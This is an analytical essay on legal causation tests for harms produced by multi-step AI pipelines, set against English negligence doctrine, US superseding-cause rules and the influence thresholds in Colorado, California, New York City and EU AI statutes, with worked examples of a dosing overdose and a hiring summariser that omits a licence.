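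Later courts have argued over how far the decision reaches, and much of the argument depends on whether an injury is divisible. An injury is divisible if its severity depends on how much harmful exposure the victim had, and indivisible if the amount makes no difference to its severity once the victim has it. The law firm Mills & Reeve gives noise-induced hearing loss as an example of a divisible injury and mesothelioma, the asbestos cancer, as an example of an indivisible one.

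In theory, the but-for test handles divisible injuries easily. If an employer's noise made a worker's deafness worse, the test applies to the extra deafness, and the employer pays for that part if anyone can measure it. Financial losses in a pipeline are often divisible too. If a billing agent overcharges a customer by £5 on each of 40 invoices, and a faulty tool caused 10 of those overcharges, the tool's vendor caused £50 of the loss.

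A wrongly frozen bank account cannot be divided in this way, and for practical purposes the baby's overdose can't be either. The drug may well do more damage at 840 mg than at 420 mg, but the misreading, the silent checking tool and the approval together produced one order, rather than each adding some of the milligrams.

### Holmes v Poeton

In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings Ltd* (2023), the Court of Appeal decided that material contribution applies to indivisible injuries too. Mr Holmes had spent 15 years cleaning engineering components with a solvent called TCE, and his employer exposed him to unsafe levels of it throughout. He was diagnosed with Parkinson's disease in 2014. According to ICLR's law report, the trial judge held the company liable for all the consequences of the disease. The Court of Appeal agreed with the judge's legal test, under which a defendant who materially contributes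 to an indivisible injury is liable for the whole of it.

Holmes still lost. Parklane Plowden's *Holmes v Poeton* (2023) notes that scientists do not understand well how Parkinson's develops, and although TCE was a risk factor, nothing showed that it had contributed to his illness. *A Source of Material Confusion* (2025), a Cambridge Law Journal note, quotes a simplified model that Lord Justice Stuart-Smith used to explain the gap in the evidence. In the model, a person has 100 units of a certain kind of brain cell and gets Parkinson's after losing 70. A court could easily find a material contribution if TCE destroyed 35 of them, but the answer is less obvious if it destroyed one. In Holmes's case, the figure could have been 0, 70 or anything in between.

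Most steps in a pipeline are well documented. The trace shows which models voted for 84 kg, and so whether a particular reading contributed. The three vendors of mislabelled training data are in a position closer to that of Holmes's employer. Tests might show that each vendor's examples raise the error rate, but that would establish only that such data can cause misreadings. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) calls this "generic causation" and explains that a claimant has to prove it first. The claimant must then show that a particular vendor's examples contributed to the misreading of this record. An expert might do this by showing that the examples shifted the model's internal settings towards this error. Without that proof, the claimant has shown only a contribution to risk, for which English law has a separate and much narrower rule.

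### Does material contribution replace the but-for test?

Suppose the evidence shows that the harm would certainly have happened without the defendant's breach. The defendant is still liable if material contribution replaces the but-for test, but not if it only relaxes the proof required, because the doctrine then helps only claimants who cannot show what would have happened without the breach.

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith treated material contribution as an exception that replaces the but-for test, following *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008). In that case, a hospital's poor care and an illness that was nobody's fault had both weakened a patient, who then choked on her vomit and suffered brain damage. The hospital was liable for all of the damage, although nobody could say whether the illness alone would have left her too weak to avoid choking.

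Others have tried to bring such cases back under the ordinary rule. *A Source of Material Confusion* cites Stapleton and another legal scholar, Steel, who reinterpret the outcome in *Bailey* in terms of but-for causation, and a 2016 decision in which the Privy Council (a London court that hears appeals from some overseas territories) proposed a cumulative version of the test. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith rejected that approach as "liable to cause confusion". The note questions whether the judges in *Bonnington* had any distinction between divisible and indivisible diseases in mind. It also objects that with an indivisible disease, it hardly matters whether the defendant destroyed one unit or 69 if nobody can say what triggered the illness. A claimant who can prove only a risk might then recover full damages.

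The objection is strong for diseases but weaker for a vote, because the mechanism is a line of code and there is no hidden trigger to find. But the choice between the two readings decides the case for the three extraction firms. Each firm is liable if material contribution replaces the but-for test, but none is liable if it only relaxes the proof required, because the trace proves that the other two models would have outvoted a correct reading. On the second reading, the claimant would have been better off if the trace had left some doubt about how the other models had voted.

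In *Holmes*, the Court of Appeal recognised that full liability might need limits where several wrongdoers produce one indivisible injury, where causes are overdetermined, or where several innocent causes operate independently. It left those questions for a case that raises them. An injury caused by a vote among three careless firms would raise the first two.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on AI harms

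According to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), Lavy, Munden and colleagues, mostly barristers, drafted the Taskforce's July 2026 Legal Statement, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs the Taskforce. The Statement does not bind any court, but judges will probably take it seriously.

The starting point is the but-for test. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports the Taskforce's view that the test can in principle apply to AI, and that in many cases a tool's autonomy has no bearing on what caused the loss. Opacity can make the test harder to apply, and Mandagere distinguishes two kinds. Evidential opacity is a gap in the facts, which experiments such as giving the system varied prompts may fill. Scientific opacity means that nobody can establish what the system would have done, even with good records.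 In such cases, the Taskforce thinks a court might "approach causation in a different way", perhaps by accepting proof of increased risk.

The final Statement also adds a discussion of material contribution. The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why the doctrine could not apply to AI, but law firms describe the doctrine in different ways. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies where several parties each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. Mills & Reeve describe a harm that would have occurred anyway, so no single contribution was a but-for cause.

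These two descriptions cover different pipelines. Both cover one of three wrong votes, because that vote was neither necessary nor sufficient for the wrong majority. If two pharmacists carelessly approve the same order at the same moment, and one approval is enough to release it, only Mills & Reeve's description covers them. Mishcon de Reya's excludes them because each approval was sufficient.

The Taskforce's example does not settle which version is right. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes it as two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100 units. If each plant discharges 60, removing either discharge keeps the river below the threshold, so both are but-for causes and the claimant needs no special rule.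 If each discharges 110, either is enough alone. With only two plants, the discharges cannot each be both unnecessary and insufficient. That requires at least three contributors, such as three plants discharging 60 units each, or three models taking a vote.

Both law firms add that the UK Supreme Court has recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle, but neither names the decision. It is most likely *Financial Conduct Authority v. Arch Insurance* (2021), which Stapleton's supporters also rely on. In that dispute over insurance for pandemic losses, the Court accepted that an event could be a cause without being necessary or sufficient on its own. If the Taskforce meant this decision, a developer could still argue that a case about interpreting insurance policies does not change the law of negligence.

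Both descriptions also assume that every contributor was at fault, which makes them narrower than *Bonnington* and *Bailey*, where the other cause was innocent. Under either description, as under Stapleton's approach, a careless extraction firm would escape liability if the other two firms had taken proper care.

### What does the limiting

Almost every failure in the dosing example passes these lower tests. The misreading, the missing flag and the careless approval each made a more than trivial contribution. A hospital manager who set the pharmacist's workload probably passes too. If causation rules out so little, some other part of the law has to limit liability.

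| Rule | What the claimant shows | What keeps liability in check |
|---|---|---|
| Railway injuries | Negligence played any part | Only employees can sue, only for injuries at work, and the railway must have been careless about a foreseeable harm |
| Whistleblowing | The complaint helped to cause the dismissal | The complaint must be of a protected kind, and the employer can prove it would have done the same anyway |
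| Material contribution | The breach added more than trivially to the harm | The defendant must have owed and breached a duty, and pays only for its own part of a divisible injury |

The fault requirement does much to narrow which contributors count. In railway cases, the *negligence* must have played a part in the harm, so the same approach would exclude a dosing model that multiplied correctly. But foreseeability limits only what counts as negligence, and the harm need not come about in a foreseeable way. In *Gallick v. Baltimore & Ohio* (1963), a railway had let a foul pool containing dead rats and pigeons collect near its track. An insect bit an employee standing nearby, the bite became infected, and he lost both legs. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the jury's findings in his favour.

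Railway law's limits on who can sue would be harder to apply to AI. A railway can identify its employees, but a model developer may have millions of users, whose mistakes can injure people who have never heard of the developer. An "any part" rule for developers would therefore create much broader liability than the same words do in railway law, unless a legislature also restricted who could sue and for what.

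English law requires a contribution to be more than trivial, and this limit is part of the causal test. Whether a contribution meets it can depend on the pipeline's layout, as can the size of a "substantial factor". One failed call out of ten probably counts, but one out of a thousand may not, unless a court groups the calls by the party responsible.

Accident investigators can use a broader test. Under the international rules for investigating air accidents, a contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, and naming one does not imply fault or liability. An investigator looking into the overdose could list the faint decimal point, the crowded screen and the night-time staffing, because the aim is to prevent another overdose. A claimant's lawyer should not treat these factors as legal causes, because some may involve no carelessness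 and others may have raised the risk without making any difference that night.

### A defendant who holds the logs

The two-stage burden is appealing when the defendant controls the evidence. An employer knows why it dismissed someone, while the employee usually has to guess. Likewise, a hospital or vendor may hold the trace, the model version and the settings, while the baby's parents have only the medical notes. Under the ordinary rule, a missing log hurts the claimant, who has to prove what would have happened. A two-stage rule shifts that disadvantage to the defendant, which gives firms a good reason to keep records.

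The comparison with employment is weaker than it looks, though, because a trace records what the pipeline did, while the second stage is about what it would have done if someone had been more careful. The hospital may have a complete trace and still not know how a properly tested model would have read the record, because only the developer can build and run one. The developer may never have seen that trace. The pharmacist is in the worst position, with no logs, no access to the models and perhaps no memory of an order approved in a few seconds.

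A fairer version would give each defendant the burden of proof only for facts within its control. The developer would have to prove what its tests would have found, and the hospital would have to prove what its pharmacists would have done with enough time to read. The claimant should still have to show first that the carelessness contributed to the overdose, which may require a court to order disclosure of the trace at the outset. American judges would probably want a statute before going this far in an ordinary negligence case, since Congress wrote the whistleblower framework and set its standard of proof.

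## Influence thresholds in AI statutes

According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), Colorado's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that shift the burden of proof to employers. If an employer reviewed an automated score before making a hiring decision, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise. This presumption helps determine whether the employer had to tell applicants about the software and offer them certain rights, but applicants can't use it to claim damages under the Act.

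Most causal wording in AI statutes determines which systems are subject to duties, such as notices, audits and record-keeping, and those duties usually begin before anyone is harmed. A court can examine one outcome in detail afterwards, whereas a company has to know in advance whether its software is covered. Mistakes are also less serious, because a company that the test wrongly includes has to send some unnecessary notices but doesn't have to pay for somebody else's loss. Legislators can therefore reasonably set the threshold lower than a court would in a negligence case.

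Hiring is a better example here than the overdose because nearly all these laws cover hiring, while Colorado exempts most hospitals from the relevant duties. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications for a job. A language model, the summariser, condenses each application to half a page. A ranker then scores the summaries out of 100. A recruiter opens the 20 highest-scoring files and invites five people to interview. Dana holds the professional licence the job requires, but the summariser leaves it out. The ranker gives her 61 points and puts her 34th, so the recruiter never opens her file. If the summary had included her licence, she would have scored 80, come 12th and got an interview.

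The omission is a but-for cause of Dana's rejection. The ranker correctly processed the information it received, as did the dosing model that multiplied 84 by 10.

### Colorado's old and new tests

Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024, regulated AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or a home. Its test differed from the common-law test of the same name. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) explains that the factor only had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome, whether or not it did. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect.

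The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026 and which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to "automated decision-making technology", meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, recommendations or other information for decisions about people. The software is covered only if it "materially influences" a consequential decision, for which there are two requirements:

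- **Size:** the output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, which means a more than negligible one.
- **Effect:** the output affects the outcome, "including by" scoring, ranking, classifying or recommending, by constraining the choice, or by changing in some other meaningful way how someone makes the decision.

Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

Lawyers disagree about whether the new test sets a higher or lower bar than the old one. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* suggests it may be lower, because "substantial factor" likely demanded more than "non-de minimis". ZwillGen considers the new test somewhat narrower, since the output must now actually affect the outcome. The law blog Byte Back agrees, and adds that the old test set no minimum level of influence. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated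 Framework* also called the wording a higher bar when it was still a proposal.

The 2024 Act defined "substantial factor" very widely, which makes Goodwin's reading less natural than it would be if the Act had left the term undefined. Any output that affected an outcome must have been capable of affecting it, and any output that was a real factor in a decision must have assisted with it. So almost everything that passes the 2026 test would have passed the 2024 test, but the reverse is not true. For example, the 2024 Act would have covered a score that a recruiter saw and ignored, because the score could have altered the decision, but the 2026 Act probably does not cover it.

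There may be exceptions, because the new effect requirement mentions altering *how* someone makes a decision, which might include changes that could never alter the result. Goodwin also points out that the new Act covers automated tools other than AI, and decisions that merely "relate to" access to a job or service. The Act could therefore cover more software than its predecessor, even though its causal test is narrower.

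### Is a recommendation enough?

Suppose a recruiter reads Dana's application, decides to reject her, and then sees that the ranker also recommended rejection. Whether the recommendation materially influenced the decision depends on how one reads "including by ... recommending".

The Act lists recommending as an example, but the list seems better read as giving ways in which software *can* affect an outcome, so somebody still has to show that a recommendation did. On a broader reading, every recommendation that someone uses in a decision affects the outcome, and the effect requirement would exclude almost nothing. The narrower reading fits the drafting history, because legislators replaced "capable of altering" with "affects", which would be pointless if producing a recommendation were enough. They also authorised the attorney general to create presumptions about material influence, which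 would hardly be necessary for recommendations if every one of them qualified automatically.

Colorado's Act requires employers to notify applicants before using a covered tool, when no one can know whether it will change the result for a particular person. "Affects the outcome" therefore can't sensibly mean that the decision would have been different without the software. At the notice stage, the phrase has to refer to how the employer intends to use the tool. After a rejection, the employer must also explain the tool's role in that decision within thirty days, so the same phrase then has to describe what happened to one applicant. Colorado's definition has to cover both ideas, which the Second Circuit separated in Murray's whistleblower case when it objected to jurors considering what "tended to" affect a decision.

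### The attorney general's presumption

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, tried to settle some of this. It proposed presuming material influence when software limits the options, sets a threshold, or produces a rank, score, recommendation or similar inference, provided that

1. the output is about the person concerned,
2. the decision-maker reviews it, or someone uses it to screen what the decision-maker sees, and
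3. it is consistent with the outcome.

Dana's case meets all three conditions. The recruiter never saw her score, but the ranker kept her file out of view, and her low rank is consistent with her rejection. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect the law to cover any tool that ranks or scores people.

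Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to the third condition in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. He argued that it confuses correlation with causation because it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion.

When an employer rejects most applicants, agreement between a recruiter and the ranking software is very weak evidence that the software influenced the decisions. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 180 of 200 applicants, and a recruiter who ignores it also rejects 180. If the two sets of judgments are unrelated, they will still agree on about 162 rejections (0.9 × 0.9 × 200). About nine in ten of the recruiter's rejections will therefore match the software's recommendations, even though the software influenced none of them.

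The condition still usefully filters out cases where the recruiter rejected someone with a high score. Without it, that score would raise the presumption even though it favored the candidate. Staney's account of the adopted rule refers only to an output that the employer reviewed, so the attorney general may have dropped the condition. If so, the presumption applies more often, even though the Chamber won its argument about correlation.

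In either form, the employer can rebut the presumption, for instance with a record of what the recruiter read and when. One of the August proposals gave the example of a recruiter who writes down a judgment before seeing the software's output. According to Staney, relevant evidence under the adopted rules includes the other material the recruiter consulted, the time available for the decision and the recruiter's power to depart from the score.

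### How small is "de minimis"?

The August notice offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis if it has only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact on the outcome, and it does not become de minimis just because other factors played a larger part. Under Standard 2, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw reports that the interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2, which the Chamber supported. The kinds of evidence that Staney lists resemble those in Standard 2, so the final rules may well include that standard.

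Standard 2 restores the phrase that the legislature had just removed, but without its 2024 definition. It also makes coverage depend on the relative size of the software's contribution, which is hard to measure. In an example from the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the full rules, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as each interviewer's score. The software therefore supplies half the total if there was one interviewer and a fifth if there were four.

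A fifth is clearly not trifling, so Standard 1 covers the software in both cases. Under Standard 2, coverage depends on whether one compares the software with each interviewer or with all four together. The four together have four times the software's share, and under that comparison an employer could take its software outside the Act by adding interviewers. The Department gave this as an example of a disclosure the Act would require, which suggests it regarded an equal share as enough.

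### Summarisers and component makers

The Act excludes tools that an individual uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A related exclusion applies only if the system produces no score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The August notice defined "other inference" as an opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. A summariser that writes "eight years in sales, three employers" therefore probably falls outside the Act, while one that writes "changes jobs too often" probably falls within it.

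Dana's summariser did neither. It left out a fact, and an omission is not obviously an inference. If the employer had no ranker, and a recruiter read the 200 summaries and rejected everyone whose summary mentioned no licence, Dana would lose the job because of the software's mistake. But the employer would have used only a summarising tool and would probably owe her no notice. The exclusion depends on the kind of output a tool produces, but a factual summary can be as decisive as a score.

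In the original pipeline, however, the summaries go to a ranker, so the employer isn't using the summariser *solely* to inform a person. The summariser's maker may also have duties of its own. Under the Act, a "developer" includes anyone who makes a component that is designed, marketed or contracted for use in a covered system, unless somebody else builds the component into the system without the maker's actual knowledge. A firm that sells its summariser for use with hiring software is therefore a developer, but a firm that sells a general document tool isn't if it doesn't know that an employer has connected the tool to a ranker.

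This is a sensible way to divide responsibility in a pipeline with many suppliers, though it gives component makers a reason to avoid learning how customers use their products. The August draft partly addressed this problem by requiring a company that builds other firms' covered components into its own product, and sells that product, to collect the components' documentation and pass it to its customers. The notice also raised, but did not settle, the question of who should be responsible when a staffing agency runs the software and an employer relies on the result. That question would be even harder to answer for an orchestrator that chooses its own tools during a task, because a tool's maker may learn of the task only afterwards, or never.

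### Human review and discrimination claims

After a rejection, Dana can ask for "meaningful human review", which the employer must provide to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision,
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training for the task,
- not default to the system's output, and
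- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors.

In Dana's case, the primary evidence is her application, which includes the licence. Someone who reread only the half-page summary would repeat the mistake.

This is a right to reconsideration, and the Act doesn't exempt employers who provide such a review in advance. ZwillGen notes that an employer might still argue that its software has no material influence if a person examines every output alongside the inputs and makes an independent judgment. That argument depends on what the recruiter does, so a written policy alone shouldn't be enough.

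The influence test also applies after harm in one situation, a lawsuit under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws. Suppose the summariser omits licences more often from applications by people educated abroad, and Dana sues under those laws. The developer can be liable only to the extent that the employer used the software as the developer intended and the software materially influenced the decision. Liability is then divided between the developer and the employer according to their relative fault. Contract terms that would make one side pay for the other's discrimination are void.

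The Act does not create joint and several liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so any right Dana already has to recover in full from either company should survive. Goodwin's summary that the law "rules out" such liability goes further than the text.

To hold a developer liable, Dana would have to prove both material influence and unlawful discrimination, the latter under whatever causal test the anti-discrimination law uses. A developer whose software had only a negligible influence is protected even if that influence tipped the decision, whereas negligence law would usually treat the same contribution as a but-for cause.

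### When Colorado can enforce the Act

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice and record-keeping duties, and a lawsuit may delay enforcement. x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 Act in federal court in April 2026. The resulting order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, also applies to the replacement. It bars the attorney general from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

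On 8 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was still suspended. If the court hasn't ruled by 1 January, companies will have duties under the Act that nobody can yet enforce. The order permanently protects them from enforcement over violations during that period, because it depends on when a violation occurs, not when the attorney general acts. Once enforcement begins, a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation. Crenshaw adds that the attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations".

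### California, New York City and Europe

California's rules on automated decisions also apply to hiring from 1 January 2027, but their threshold is much higher. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who just clicks through a list of scores doesn't meet this standard, so the rules would cover the software that produced them.

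A statute can cover the same ranker for some applicants and not for others. The recruiter properly considers the top 20 people on the list, but nobody considers the other 180, including Dana, so for them the ranker has completely replaced human judgment.

New York City's hiring law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires a bias audit and advance notice for tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this threshold only if the employer relies on its score or similar output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including human judgment.

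The EU AI Act treats software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk, which brings a long list of duties. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. To qualify, a system must be intended for one of four limited purposes, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for an assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work, can never qualify. The hiring duties were due to begin in August 2026, but Goodwin reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay implementation.

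EU data protection law already restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies to a chain of two companies. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bank would have been the only decision-maker, even though only SCHUFA could explain the score.

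That reasoning suits pipelines well because it allows one outcome to involve more than one decision by different companies. If a ranker's vendor runs the software itself and employers draw strongly on its scores, the fact that a recruiter sent the rejection doesn't exempt the vendor. The ruling is less helpful about the summariser because it produces a description rather than a score.

### The hiring pipeline under each test

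The table compares two recruiters. One opens only the top 20 files, as in Dana's case. The other reads all 200 applications in full, understands the scores and treats them as a minor aid.

| Test | Summariser | Ranker, if the recruiter opens only the top 20 | Ranker, if the recruiter reads every application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Probably covered, because the summary could alter the result | Covered | Covered |
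| Colorado, 2026 | Covered only as a component of the ranking system | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
| California | Probably not covered by itself | Covered for applicants whose files nobody opens | Not covered |
| New York City | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Possibly exempt as preparation, unless it profiles people | High-risk | High-risk |
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Probably not covered | Covered | Not covered, because the recruiter does not draw strongly on the score |

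In Dana's case, the ranker meets every test even though it made no mistake, while the summariser, which did make one, probably doesn't meet most of them. This makes some sense because the laws are meant to ensure that people are told when software helped to judge them, and the ranker did most of the judging. But a court shouldn't use any of these tests to decide who caused Dana's loss.

None of the tests imposes duties on the recruiter as a step in the pipeline, but all except the EU AI Act's depend on how the recruiter behaves. The Act classifies software mainly by its intended purpose, so a vendor can work out its legal position before selling the software. However, a recruiter's careful reading does not help the employer under Article 6(3).

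Duplicated steps also cause problems under these statutes. Suppose the employer buys rankers from two firms and gives each score 30 per cent of the total weight, with 25 per cent for interview notes and 15 per cent for experience. New York City's weighting rule covers neither tool, because neither score has more weight than every other criterion, but it would cover a single ranker with their combined weight of 60 per cent. In Colorado, the employer might try to rebut the presumption for each ranker by citing the other as independent information. The attorney general should reject that argument and consider the two scores together, since the rebuttal is meant to show that a *person* made an independent judgment.

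An employer in New York can also change whether a tool is covered by relabelling its criteria, even if the decision is made in the same way. If the automated score has 30 per cent of the weight, and interviews and experience have 35 per cent each, the tool is not covered. If the employer splits interviews and experience into two criteria each, at 17.5 per cent apiece, the automated score has the greatest weight and the tool is covered.

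Random outputs are much less of a problem for these laws than for the but-for test. A ranker might give Dana 61 on one run and 74 on the next, but each law concerns the score's role in the process, which is the same on both runs.

### Catastrophic harm and incident reports

Laws about the most capable AI models use causal wording for much larger harms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

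The one provision of the Act that deals directly with pipelines excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. Suppose an agent breaks into a power company using an ordinary password-cracking program. If the model chose the target and planned the attack, it clearly made a material contribution. If it only translated the program's error messages, it probably didn't. The Act gives little guidance on cases between these two, because it doesn't define "materially contribute". English judges have argued for decades over a very similar phrase, but a developer assessing a future risk needs only a rough answer, because it can't yet know what the other software will do.

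The EU AI Act has a broader test for reporting harm that has already happened. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death, serious damage to health or certain other harms. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident after establishing a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of learning of the incident. If the extraction model in the overdose counted as a high-risk system, its misreading would qualify even though a checking tool and a pharmacist came between it and the baby. The broad test is appropriate, as it is for accident investigators, because regulators want to hear about failures before causation is settled.

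New York's legislature tried to be more exact about harm inflicted by an intervening person. The version of the RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025 covered deaths, injuries and losses that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". To count, harm inflicted by an intervening human also had to meet three conditions: the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The June 2025 wording may therefore be more useful to people drafting other statutes than to developers in New York.

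Its drafters were presumably thinking of criminals and terrorists who misuse a model. An employee who approves an agent's action without reading it also comes between the model and the harm, but that carelessness is much easier to foresee than a terrorist attack.

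## Human sign-offs and other intervening acts

The pharmacist was the last person who could have stopped the overdose, so every other defendant has a reason to blame the pharmacist. Suppose the claimant has proved that the developer skipped its tests and that a tested extraction model would have read the baby's weight correctly. This shows that the developer's carelessness made a difference, but the developer can still argue that the pharmacist's approval was a superseding cause, and it will pay nothing if the court agrees.

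Most later acts don't have this effect. American lawyers use the term "intervening cause" for anything that actively helps to produce the harm after the defendant's carelessness, and nearly every injury has several. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) gives the example of someone who dies when a gunshot wound becomes infected. The infection is an intervening cause, but the shooter is still liable for the death.

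### When a later act cuts off liability

Section 442 of the Second Restatement lists six considerations for deciding whether an intervening act is superseding. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, quotes them in its notes. The table applies them to two pharmacists, one who approves the order without reading it and one who sees that the dose is ten times too high and approves it anyway.

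| Consideration in section 442 | Approves unread | Knows and proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the later act bring about a different kind of harm? | No, an overdose was the danger all along | No |
| Does it look extraordinary in hindsight? | Not if pharmacists often do it | Yes |
| Did it operate independently of the situation the defendant created? | No, the pharmacist was handling the order that the misreading produced | Partly, because the pharmacist wasn't misled |
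| Was it an act or a failure to act? | Mainly a failure to read | An act |
| Was it a wrong for which the victim could sue? | Yes | Yes |
| How blameworthy was it? | Careless | Far worse |

The list gives no weights, so it settles little by itself. Section 447 is more definite about later carelessness, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted an early version of it in 1952. Someone else's careless act does not supersede, and the first wrongdoer stays liable, if any one of three conditions is met: the first wrongdoer should have realised that someone might act that way; a reasonable person who knew the situation would not find the act highly extraordinary; or the act was a normal response to the situation and not extraordinarily careless.

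California's instruction puts the burden on the defendant, who must prove all of the following:

- the third party acted after the defendant did,
- a reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct a highly unusual or extraordinary response,
- the defendant had no reason to expect it, and
- it led to a different kind of harm from the kind one could have expected from the defendant's conduct.

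The last requirement is the hardest for the developer to meet, because an overdose is a predictable result of a misplaced decimal point in a medicine order. But the notes also quote a decision under which an extraordinarily negligent response is enough, without proof that the harm was unforeseeable, so California law is less settled than the instruction suggests.

The Third Restatement replaces most of this with section 34, which applies the risk standard from the Iowa trampoline case even when someone else's independent act is also a factual cause. The harm must still come from a risk that made the earlier conduct wrongful. According to a comment that Abrams quotes, the section would be unnecessary if superseding causes did not have such a long history. According to Open Casebook, the two Restatements reach much the same results. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024), recounting a lower court's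 ruling about an injured rescuer, explained that even a criminal act does not break the causal chain if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks.

English lawyers call a new intervening act *novus actus interveniens*. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a Hong Kong guide to the same common-law rule, says the test is whether the later event was independent and powerful enough to displace the original breach as an effective cause of the damage. Judges decide this partly by common sense and policy.

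In an English case from the 1980s that closely resembles the dosing example, a doctor prescribed Amoxil, an antibiotic, in such bad handwriting that a pharmacist dispensed Daonil, a diabetes drug. Magrath (1988), in *Illegible prescriptions*, describes it as apparently the first case in which a patient given the wrong medicine won against the doctor as well as the pharmacist. According to Medical Law Reports' *Prendergast v Sam & Dee Ltd* (1989), one issue on appeal was whether the pharmacist's mistake had broken the chain of causation, and the Court of Appeal held that it had not. That seems right, since the danger of illegible writing is that someone may misread it.

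In *Horton v Evans & Anor* (2006), a patient sued Lloyds Pharmacy for dispensing her doctor's prescription without questioning it. Lloyds argued that a second doctor broke the chain of causation by negligently prescribing more of the medicine a few weeks later. The pharmacy lost, according to Insurance Post's *Pharmacist culpable for prescription*. An AI agent pipeline can repeat an error in a similar way, for example when an agent copies a baby's weight from last week's order.

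### Three pharmacists

Suppose one pharmacist reads the order, looks up the drug and makes a mistake, perhaps by comparing 840 mg with the range for adults. This doesn't relieve the developer under any of the rules. People who check things sometimes make mistakes, and if the pharmacist took reasonable care, there isn't even a second wrongdoer to blame. Mandagere reports a similar example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement. The developer of a tool that interprets medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and difficult for radiologists to detect. The developer can't defend a claim about such errors by saying that it relied on a radiologist's review.

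Another pharmacist approves an order without reading it. The developer might call this extraordinary carelessness, since the purpose of the approval is to have someone read the order. A decision in the California notes points out that "extraordinary" can mean either something nobody could have predicted or something an ordinary person would not do, and the court held that only the first meaning was correct. A careful pharmacist would not approve orders unread, but if half the night shift does it, it is predictable, and the developer's defence weakens as the habit becomes more common.

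The hardest case is a pharmacist who notices that a dose is ten times too high but approves it anyway to clear the queue. *Proximate Cause Decoded* (2002) suggests that it may make sense to hold only the second wrongdoer liable when that person owes the victim a duty and does nothing about an obvious danger, especially if the first wrongdoer was trying hard to be careful.

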